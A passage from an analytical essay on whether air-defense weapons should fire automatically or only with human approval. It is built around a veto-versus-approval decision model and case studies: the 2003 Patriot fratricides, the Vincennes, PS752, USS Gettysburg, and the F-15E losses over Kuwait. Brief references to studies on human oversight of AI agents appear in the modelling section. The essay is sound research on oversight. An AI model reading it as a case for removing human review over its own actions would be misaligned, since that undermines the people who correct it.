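Approval and veto give different results only for alarms that nobody answers in time. If real and false alarms are equally likely to go unanswered, the factor (1 − r) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. A veto is then better than approval when

p·d·M > (1 − p)·f·W

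How often crews respond too late affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better. That depends on whether an unanswered alarm is worth acting on. If crews take longer over doubtful objects, as seems likely, unanswered alarms will be false more often than alarms in general, which favors holding fire.

Inagaki describes a system on some combat aircraft that tells the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Acting by default makes sense here because the system does not have to tell friend from enemy, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Firing into an air corridor is different because an aircraft there may be friendly, and shooting it down by mistake could kill the people aboard.

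People sometimes stop machines that are right, so a veto can miss more threats than no review, although the table shows it missing no more. In Itoh and Inagaki's later simulator test, drivers avoided more collisions when the computer cancelled their steering than when they could overpower it. In the barrage, if the crew wrongly vetoed 1% of the shots at real missiles, it would let 88 missiles through while preventing 6 wrongful engagements.

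The default can also change how people behave. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, put 40 drivers in a simulated automated car that came up behind slow traffic. When the car needed approval to overtake, 36 gave it. When it would overtake unless the driver cancelled within six seconds, 15 cancelled. Making action the default reduced the number of automatic lane changes from 36 to 25.

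Drivers said six seconds was very little time to decide whether to cancel while faster cars were passing, so some may have cancelled as a precaution. A crew that did the same with missiles would lose much of the benefit of a veto. Approval did not guarantee a check either, because 11 drivers approved without looking in the mirror.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula treats r and v as fixed, but both can fall as alarms accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models people who check the actions of AI agents. In its model, reviewers become less reliable as they receive more cases, and the threshold for asking a person takes that decline into account. In the crowded sky, more than 95% of the alarms are false, so a better machine, by raising fewer false alarms, would also make the crew less likely to become tired or careless.

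The reviewer's errors may also resemble the machine's. If both rely on the same radar picture, the false alarms that the computer rates most likely to be missiles will probably look like missiles to the person too. A designer therefore has to measure v on the machine's actual false alarms, and research on automation bias gives reason to expect a figure below 70%. An average also doesn't show how errors cluster. A software fault that makes one type of aircraft look hostile could produce all 20 of the barrage's wrongful engagements within minutes.

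One omitted factor favors removing the person. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but that a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. An automatic weapon could use the time a reviewer would take to keep watching the target. If that cut the false alarm rate from 2% to below 0.6%, the machine alone would commit fewer wrongful engagements than the machine and reviewer together, and it would miss no threats because of late approval. Whether a few more seconds of radar data would reduce false alarms that much depends on the target, and a designer can test it.

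The least certain input is usually p. It is also the most influential, because the odds that a track is hostile differ by a factor of about 9,000 between the two cases. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of AI agents that either act or refer a decision to a person, proves that a systematic error in an agent's estimate of its chance of being right raises the agent's expected loss, and that larger errors raise it more. Crews who expect an attack can make the same kind of error, and so can a computer still using settings from the first night of a war.

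An enemy can change the inputs on purpose. It can fly missiles along airline routes to lower d, or send up cheap objects that look like missiles to raise f. If it knows that a defense fires automatically, it may try to provoke a wrongful engagement, since a downed airliner would hurt the defender more than most missiles could. Rates measured on a test range or in last month's fighting may no longer apply once the enemy adapts in these ways.

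Nobody can measure M/W, the ratio of the two harms, the way an engineer measures a false alarm rate. An analysis can instead report results for a range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for the allocation of donor kidneys, counting one kind of error as anywhere from a tenth as bad to nine times as bad as the other. For a weapon, the useful figure is the ratio at which the answer about removing review reverses.

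In the crowded sky, a supporter of automatic fire has to believe that one missed missile is worse than 36 wrongful engagements. That is plausible for a nuclear warhead heading for a city, but hard to believe for a small drone heading for an empty hangar. If a second layer of defense stops 70% of what the first layer misses, the average harm from a first-layer miss falls by 70%. To justify automatic fire, a missile that gets through both layers would then have to do more than about 119 times the harm of a wrongful engagement, up from 36. Some commanders will not accept shooting down airliners to stop missiles at any ratio. The formula can't prove them wrong, but they can use it to calculate how many missiles their refusal would let through.

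## What went wrong when Patriot was left in automatic mode?

In the spring of 2003, there were many friendly aircraft and very few enemy missiles over Iraq and Kuwait. Within two weeks of the invasion, US Army Patriot batteries had shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 had also fired on a Patriot radar that was targeting it.

### A mode borrowed from nuclear defense

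Patriot waits for an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence the computer's choices.

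One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computers ran the battle. That suited a system meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a missed warhead could destroy a city and few friendly objects were likely to be in the way. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies found the logic too "brittle" there, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

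Patriot crews switched to automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was firing Scuds. The Army had begun upgrading Patriot in 1988 to hit short-range ballistic missiles like these. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, accepts that these engagements were too complex and too fast for a crew to handle step by step. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then reduced its crews' training and experience, despite wartime reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley's 1992 paper warned against this course but had no effect.

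*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes could not tell a missile from an airplane, but the results never reached operator training. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse the two, although its hits on Scuds were evidence only that it could hit a missile.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile struck it at 17,938 feet.

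The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed a target coming straight at them, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

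The RAF's board of inquiry found several faults behind that symbol. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified it, but nobody had loaded the code into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. A separate essay on the case by The Cove points out that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew that knew the two aircraft were flying together would have had good reason to doubt the symbol.

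The sources give different figures for how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, in a passage about ballistic missiles. The Cove's figure of three minutes covers the time from when the aircraft was classified to when it was destroyed. The ministry's figure deserves the most weight, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. A minute is several times longer than the destroyer captains in the Red Sea said they needed. It might also have been long enough for the computer to correct its error, since the board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

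It is less clear that Patriot fired by itself. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT course slides, says both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. But the ministry describes a crew that queried the track, had time to decide and launched the missile. If that is right, a person was effectively in the loop and agreed with the computer.

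US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody was charged or disciplined.

### The F-16

Two days later, an F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. An account from The Register, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes a reporter at the scene who thought he was under Iraqi mortar attack.

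According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, published that July, the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the radar had identified the F-16 as an enemy. The Army had not yet released its findings, so this account is less certain than the Tornado inquiry's findings. If it is correct, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, and only the pilot could have prevented one. The pilot acted without knowing whose radar it was. It is unknown whether Patriot would have fired.

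### The order that fired a missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired again. Some units added one by putting their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode and could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard had a serious flaw because crews also made launchers ready as a normal way to prepare for an attack, and doing so now allowed the computer to fire.

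Crews had another reason to be careful, because their radars were showing missiles that did not exist. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, was embedded with a Patriot battalion before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), he describes an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into the operations center and shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an Army briefing later acknowledged that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

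Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a bombing mission near Karbala on the night of April 2. Riggs's Army sources say the screens of a unit called Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and about to land on Echo. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and it also showed up at the battalion's control center. With seconds left, the tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

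Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an airplane, but the interceptors had launched before anyone checked.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command's investigation found that two batteries had misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley later said that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track where there was no object. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working,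 which makes the question hard to settle. On either account, restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not protect the jet, because the computer classified which tracks were ballistic missiles.

Several people could have prevented the shot. The director could have asked for the track's speed before giving the order, and the battery's crew could have taken the system out of automatic mode. After the launch, someone could have aborted the interceptor. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting it, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. He says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, but Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures. Both could be true if practice had drifted from the written rules.

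The best evidence that a real second look could have worked comes from Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Its screens suddenly showed White's flight lead's aircraft, which was still in the air, as a ballistic missile too. Alpha was farther from the apparent threat and had more time. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's system showed 15 missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the battalion. Echo had authority to shoot, but its crew no longer trusted the system and held fire. Their doubts came only after a pilot had died, and Riggs relies on unnamed sources for these events.

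### What the 18 percent counts

The Army usually says that 18 percent of Patriot engagements were fratricides, or attacks on friendly forces. US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. This rate excludes the F-16, because Patriot did not fire at it, and it excludes every false track that a crew rejected. It is also based on so few engagements that it would have risen to 25 percent if Alpha Battery had fired at the second F/A-18 and hit it.

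Patriot attacked far fewer than 18 percent of the friendly aircraft it detected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Since many batteries could detect the same flight, the error rate per detection was even lower.

The record was still bad because real targets were rare, as in the crowded-sky example. There were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. With nine real missiles, keeping fratricides below 1 percent of engagements would have required an error rate of less than one in 450,000 flights. The board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success and accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic system, but it found such a system poorly suited to the war the crews were fighting.

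### Taking Patriot out of the fight

Patriot units operated under Air Force control, and after one shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the war never tested the new rule.

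By Bertuccelli's rough estimates, an Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes. Detecting it took about 20 seconds, confirming what it was took 10 to 60, and selecting a launcher and loading the data took another 20. With a three-minute flight, that leaves 80 to 130 seconds for both the interceptor's flight and the call to the Air Force. A quick call might fit, but a bad connection or a request for more information could make it take too long.

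So the Air Force stopped letting the machine fire without approval and required permission that might often come too late. It could have kept approval inside the battery, where Bertuccelli's 10 to 60 seconds already include a human check. That would have been faster, but it would have left the decision with crews the Air Force no longer trusted.

### What a human approval step would have fixed

Requiring human approval would have helped least in the Tornado case, because the people approving the shot would have had the same evidence as the actual crew: a missile symbol heading toward them and no answer to their IFF query. A working IFF would have prevented the engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence. Narrower classification rules probably would have too, and neither fix depends on whether a human approves the shot.

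The IFF failure was also foreseeable. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also wanted more protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Requiring human approval would have prevented more wrongful shots if crews had had a better air picture and better training. An Army board of inquiry criticized training that drilled routines instead of judgment, and Hawley quotes a description of the culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." A crew with those habits and no outside information would probably have approved most of what the computer recommended, so v, the chance in the decision model that review stops a wrongful shot, would have been close to zero.

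Hawley had warned of these problems for a decade, so he has an interest in having been right. But the Defense Science Board independently reached much the same conclusion, and the RAF board also listed training among the causes of the Tornado's loss.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the case where requiring approval would most likely have helped. Nobody at the battalion meant to order a launch. If Patriot had required a separate command to fire after the launchers were ready, the crew would have had another chance to check the track's speed. They might still have fired, since they believed a missile was seconds from hitting them, but the decision would at least have been deliberate.

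In the F-16 incident, requiring human approval to fire would have prevented a launch while the crew was away from the console. The radar could still have targeted the aircraft, so the pilot might well have attacked the battery anyway.

### Patriot since 2003

The Army later fixed the launcher problem by letting operators keep launchers ready without also giving them permission to fire. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes the feature, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

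Training has improved more slowly. The Army added exercises based on the 2003 accidents and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the faults found in Iraq, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported in fiscal 2013 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had found in tests of the two previous software versions. Before the latest test, the Army had made matters worse by transferring many of the unit's experienced operators. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had still not been lengthened much and that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

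Patriot crews fought a large ballistic missile attack in June 2025, when Iran fired on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. In remarks quoted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said soldiers turned a key that gave a young lieutenant control of the missiles, and the lieutenant would have about two minutes to act. That is twice as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had in 2003. The crew at Al Udeid also knew that an attack was likely and had orders to point its batteries north. These conditions were much better for both human review and automatic fire. The key shows who controlled the launchers, but not which firing mode they used.

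In March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and early rumors blamed a ground-based air defense system. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. If so, the losses should not be counted as Patriot failures.

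## Do people who keep the firing decision make fewer mistakes?

People have also shot down friendly and civilian aircraft when no automatic mode was involved. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. Another American cruiser shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and press reports say that one fighter pilot fired at all three. If the people involved had enough time and still got it wrong, lack of time is not the main problem, and a faster machine might not help.

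### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used that airport, and earlier reports had placed Iranian F-14 fighters there. The cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

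The crew of the Vincennes had enough information to identify Flight 655 as an airliner, according to an essay from The Cove on automation and air-defense accidents. The plane was in an approved civilian corridor and its transponder was sending friendly codes, but the operators labeled it hostile by hand. Other ships in the task force had labeled it friendly, but the ships had no single shared air picture, and the Vincennes crew did not use the other ships' identification. The essay blames stress, fixation on the target and "unconscious distortion" of information, in which people who expect an attack read the data as confirming one.

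In the best-known example of that distortion, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. The Navy's 1988 investigation found from the ship's own recordings that the aircraft had been climbing since takeoff.

The captain had just under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is more than ten times as long as the slowest decision Commander Robertson described in the Red Sea, although this captain was also fighting a surface battle. Rereading the altitude or asking another ship would have taken seconds, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it for one of those checks.

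### Ukraine International Airlines 752

In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at US installations in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then put air-defense units around Tehran on high alert in case the United States struck back. On January 8 the operator of one of those units, a Tor-M1 short-range missile vehicle, fired two missiles at an airliner that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, after mistaking it for a cruise missile. All 176 people aboard died.

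The operator's data were wrong in this case. Janes (2020) reports that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north. An Iranian report from July 2020 put the error at 107 degrees, and Iran's final report in 2021 put it at 105. As a result, an airliner climbing away from the international airport seemed to be approaching from a different direction.

Iran's civil aviation body blamed the shootdown of Flight PS752 on operator error, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). A Canadian government team disputed how much operator error explains. Its report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, lists the errors that Iran acknowledged: the misalignment, a communication failure between the unit and its coordination center, the misidentification, and a launch that broke military procedure.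 The procedure required the operator to wait for an order, and so not to fire if the center was silent.

The Canadian team argues that the unit's immediate commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment, and that a working command system would have prevented the shootdown. The team's chapter *Command and Control Failures* suggests that the communications network or the command staff may have been overloaded.

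A senior Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. If a cruise missile really had been that close, the operator might not have had time to call the coordination center. But the crew could have checked the vehicle's alignment at any time after parking it. A few more seconds to decide would have done little good unless the call got through. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that the second missile exploded 12 seconds after the first, which left almost no time to reconsider between them.

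### USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s

On the night of December 21, 2024, aircraft from the carrier Harry S. Truman struck Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time. The Houthis answered sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defense.

Late that night Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier after refueling other jets. About a minute later it fired at a second F/A-18. The first crew ejected just before the missile reached their jet. The second crew stayed aboard, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

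The cruiser's crew believed that the jets were cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation to describe how many sources of identification had failed:

- The ship's IFF had been breaking down intermittently. It sometimes displayed old replies or failed to display encrypted ones, and the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty.
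- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had become less reliable over several weeks. It had also been down for about three hours that evening.
- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

People on the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were therefore labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and a crew that trusted its IFF would have read the missing replies as a bad sign.

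The Washington Times (2025) reports that the investigation found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The captain knew that the night's plan had changed, because he had called his superiors to question the use of strike jets against incoming drones and missiles. But the cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not push back hard enough against a bad decision.

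Warnings began almost as soon as the first missile was in the air. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. People either ignored the calls to cease fire or did not hear them.

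The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose). They judged him on everything he could have known, including the equipment faults, which he could have allowed for.

Extra time would probably have helped more with the second shot than with the first. The radio warning came because the cruiser was already shooting, so waiting before the first shot would not have produced it. Another minute before the second launch might have let the warning reach the captain. But if the second jet had been a missile, he could have lost the ship by waiting that minute. In the earlier illustrative example, a crew facing a missile at 300 meters per second had only 60 seconds to decide.

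### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

CENTCOM's short statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement does not name the weapon and says the cause was under investigation.

The other details come from press reports. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the American jets. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The single-pilot account could be consistent with CENTCOM's, since fighters are part of a country's air defenses. But in *Iranian F-5 pilots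 claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, Binnie (2026) called it uncorroborated more than three months later.

The pilot, if there was one, had reason to expect enemy aircraft. The Aviationist's *Report Claims Iranian F-5 Bombed U.S. Base in Kuwait* (2026) recounts an NBC News report that an Iranian F-5 had bombed Camp Buehring, a US base in Kuwait. Three men who appeared on Iranian state television as the raid's pilots said the attack had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at their allies, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

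The distance is harder to explain. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) examines an unverified video that appears to show the F/A-18 close enough for its pilot to see the F-15E he had hit. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site he could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He thought a ground controller might have led the pilot to see what he expected to see, but found even that hard to believe. Still, pilots can misidentify aircraft even after a close look. In 1994 American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq as hostile and shot them down, killing 26 people.

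The public doesn't know how long the shooter had or which checks he skipped, though investigators may. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still cites only CENTCOM's March announcement for these losses. We can therefore conclude little about time pressure from this case.

The same is true of the most recent case, in which an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on December 4, after Iranian drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the investigation is still open.

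### Was time the problem?

The crew of the Vincennes could have held their fire, and the airliner would have flown on to Dubai. They took it for an attacking F-14, so they acted within the time they would have had against one. When a crew fires on a harmless target, any time pressure they felt from the target itself was imagined, and it came from the same misidentification that made the shot a mistake.

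The crews were also under real time pressure from other threats. Gunboats were attacking the Vincennes, and Houthi missiles and drones were attacking the Truman's group, which took attention away from the tracks that needed a second look. More staff, or software that handled the routine tracks, could have relieved this kind of pressure without giving a machine permission to fire.

| | Time to decide | Identification data | Could the same data have misled a machine? |
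| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | Under 4 minutes | Mostly correct, but misread | Less likely |
| Flight 752 | 10 seconds, by Iran's account | Direction wrong by about 105 degrees | Yes, in any check that uses direction |
| Gettysburg | About a minute between the two shots | IFF and data link unreliable | Yes, if it relied on them |
| Kuwait | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The strongest reason to doubt that a faster machine would have done better is that it would have relied on bad identification data. A computer on the Tor-M1 could have compared the airliner's path with a stored map of civilian corridors, but because the radar was misaligned, the path would have appeared in the wrong place. A quick automatic shot would also have removed any chance of a call getting through to the coordination center.

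According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's fault in how IFF worked with other systems "was across the board" and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. The Navy says it has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. An automatic mode that treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy could have repeated the Gettysburg's mistake on any ship with the fault. It might also have fired at the third jet, which the cruiser's crew had targeted and then spared.

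People can also repeat a mistake quickly. Gettysburg fired at two jets within about a minute, and if the press accounts are right, the Kuwaiti pilot fired at three. Once someone believes the enemy is attacking, the next friendly aircraft looks like part of the attack. Requiring a human decision for each shot is therefore a weaker safeguard when every decision rests on the same false belief.

### Would a machine have read the data better?

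The Vincennes shootdown is the best case for removing people from the firing decision. The ship's equipment correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but frightened crew members misreported it. A computer can compare two altitude readings without fear of gunboats or expectations about the answer affecting the result.

The Cove essay makes this argument for both airliners, suggesting that Aegis might have classified Flight 655 as friendly in automatic mode and that the Tor-M1 might have done the same for Flight 752. It offers some evidence in the Vincennes case, reporting that the air-defense systems on the other ships "automatically correlated" the airliner as friendly. This is close to a direct comparison between people and machines tracking the same aircraft, but the essay is a secondary account, and the systems on those ships may have had different settings.

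The argument is much weaker for Flight 752. By the essay's own account, the Guards had probably set very broad criteria, with a low threshold for firing. Automatic mode would have applied those criteria to an aircraft that seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. It might have held fire because of the airliner's transponder codes, but only if the unit could read them and someone had configured the computer to rely on them.

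A machine might also have helped on the Gettysburg, despite the faulty IFF. A jet slowing to land on a carrier does not fly much like an anti-ship missile, and a program that checked speed and altitude could have flagged the mismatch. That would have depended on the quality of the radar track, which the helicopter landing had interrupted shortly before.

Even where the machine would have read the data better, it need not make the firing decision. The Vincennes needed a correct label on the track and an alarm when the crew's reports contradicted the recorded altitude. A computer can supply both while the captain decides whether to fire. The essay similarly recommends a human check in every mode, including automatic.

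The drawback of that arrangement is that a captain may overrule a correct "friendly" label, as the operators on the Vincennes did when they labeled the airliner by hand. A designer could let the computer block a shot at anything it classifies as friendly unless a second officer agrees to override it. Using automation to prevent a shot requires far less trust than using it to start one. This block would not have protected the F/A-18s while they were labeled "unknown".

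### Why accidents can't supply an error rate

An error rate is the number of wrongful shots divided by the number of friendly or civilian aircraft that the person or machine could have shot at. Almost nobody publishes the second number, so counts of wrongful shots by people and by machines can rarely be turned into error rates and compared.

Reports from the Red Sea allow two rough estimates of the error rate, and they differ widely. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. If those were the only other targets, a third of the objects the group fired at were friendly jets. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy assets more than 200 times since October 2023. If each attempt led to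 one engagement, and Gettysburg's two shots were the only mistaken ones, the error rate was about 1 percent.

The gap between that 1 percent and Patriot's 18 percent in 2003 is worthless as evidence that people are far safer than machines. The 1 percent is based on a count of attempted Houthi attacks, and one attempt may involve several missiles or none that a ship had to shoot down. The Patriot figure comes from only 11 engagements, so the usual statistical test puts the underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. It is also unclear which cases were human decisions and which were machine decisions. A person apparently approved the shot at the Tornado, and the count of Houthi attacks does not show which mode the Navy's ships were using when they responded.

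Counting losses instead of shots causes a different distortion. The Congressional Research Service lists five crewed American combat jets destroyed in flight during the war with Iran by early October, three of them by friendly fire. That share is high partly because Iran shot down so few, so it doesn't show that Kuwaiti pilots were wrong most of the time.

Ukraine's air force publishes how many drones and missiles it shoots down. That sample is much larger, but it covers only successes against real threats and doesn't include the friendly aircraft that crews looked at and correctly left alone.

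Correct decisions to hold fire usually leave no public record, whether a crew checks a doubtful track and recognizes an airliner or a computer correctly ignores one. We know about Gettysburg's third jet because the ship had already fired at two others and the Navy investigated. We can therefore learn a lot from a collection of shootdowns about how mistaken shootdowns happen, but very little about how often they happen.

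Secrecy makes the sample worse. The Navy blacked out many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions, and Iran gave the Canadian team no substantive information about what its military had done to prevent a misidentification. Even Congress's researchers have no access to classified damage assessments, so they compile aircraft losses from news reports and public statements, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026).

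A military could make a fairer comparison using data it already collects. During a deployment, it could run the automatic firing logic without connecting it to the weapons, record every track the computer would have fired at, and compare that list with what the crew did. The comparison would then cover the same air traffic and the same faulty IFF. Rare errors would take a long time to appear, and peaceful deployments would show little about behavior under attack, so the military would also need to replay combat recordings to crews who do not know the outcome.

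## Can a supervisor with a veto stop a mistake in time?

A common compromise is to keep a person on the loop with a veto. Supporters hope this will combine the machine's speed with the person's judgment.

To stop a wrongful shot, the supervisor has to be paying attention, doubt the machine's answer, work out what is really happening and act before it is too late. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor who reaches each of these steps completes it 90, 50, 70 and 60 percent of the time, respectively. The supervisor would stop about 19 percent of wrongful shots, despite completing each step at least half the time.

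A veto also takes time to use. If the computer waits for an objection before firing, it loses some of the time that automation was meant to save. If it fires immediately, the supervisor can only abort the interceptor in flight, as Patriot operators can. In the earlier ship example, that flight lasts about 6 seconds.

### Staying alert

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step each second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. People missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour.

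Later research cited in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) similarly found that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it.

Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, but the jumps came 24 times an hour. A Patriot crew might go a whole deployment without seeing the computer misclassify an aircraft as a missile. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defense school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

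Shorter watches would help, and they require more staff rather than more decision time. The computer can also sound an alarm before it fires, so nobody has to watch the screen constantly. But a supervisor who relies on the alarm starts thinking about the situation only when it sounds. Even an alert crew can fail to stop a mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 noticed the track and queried it, then accepted the computer's label.

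### Accepting the machine's answer

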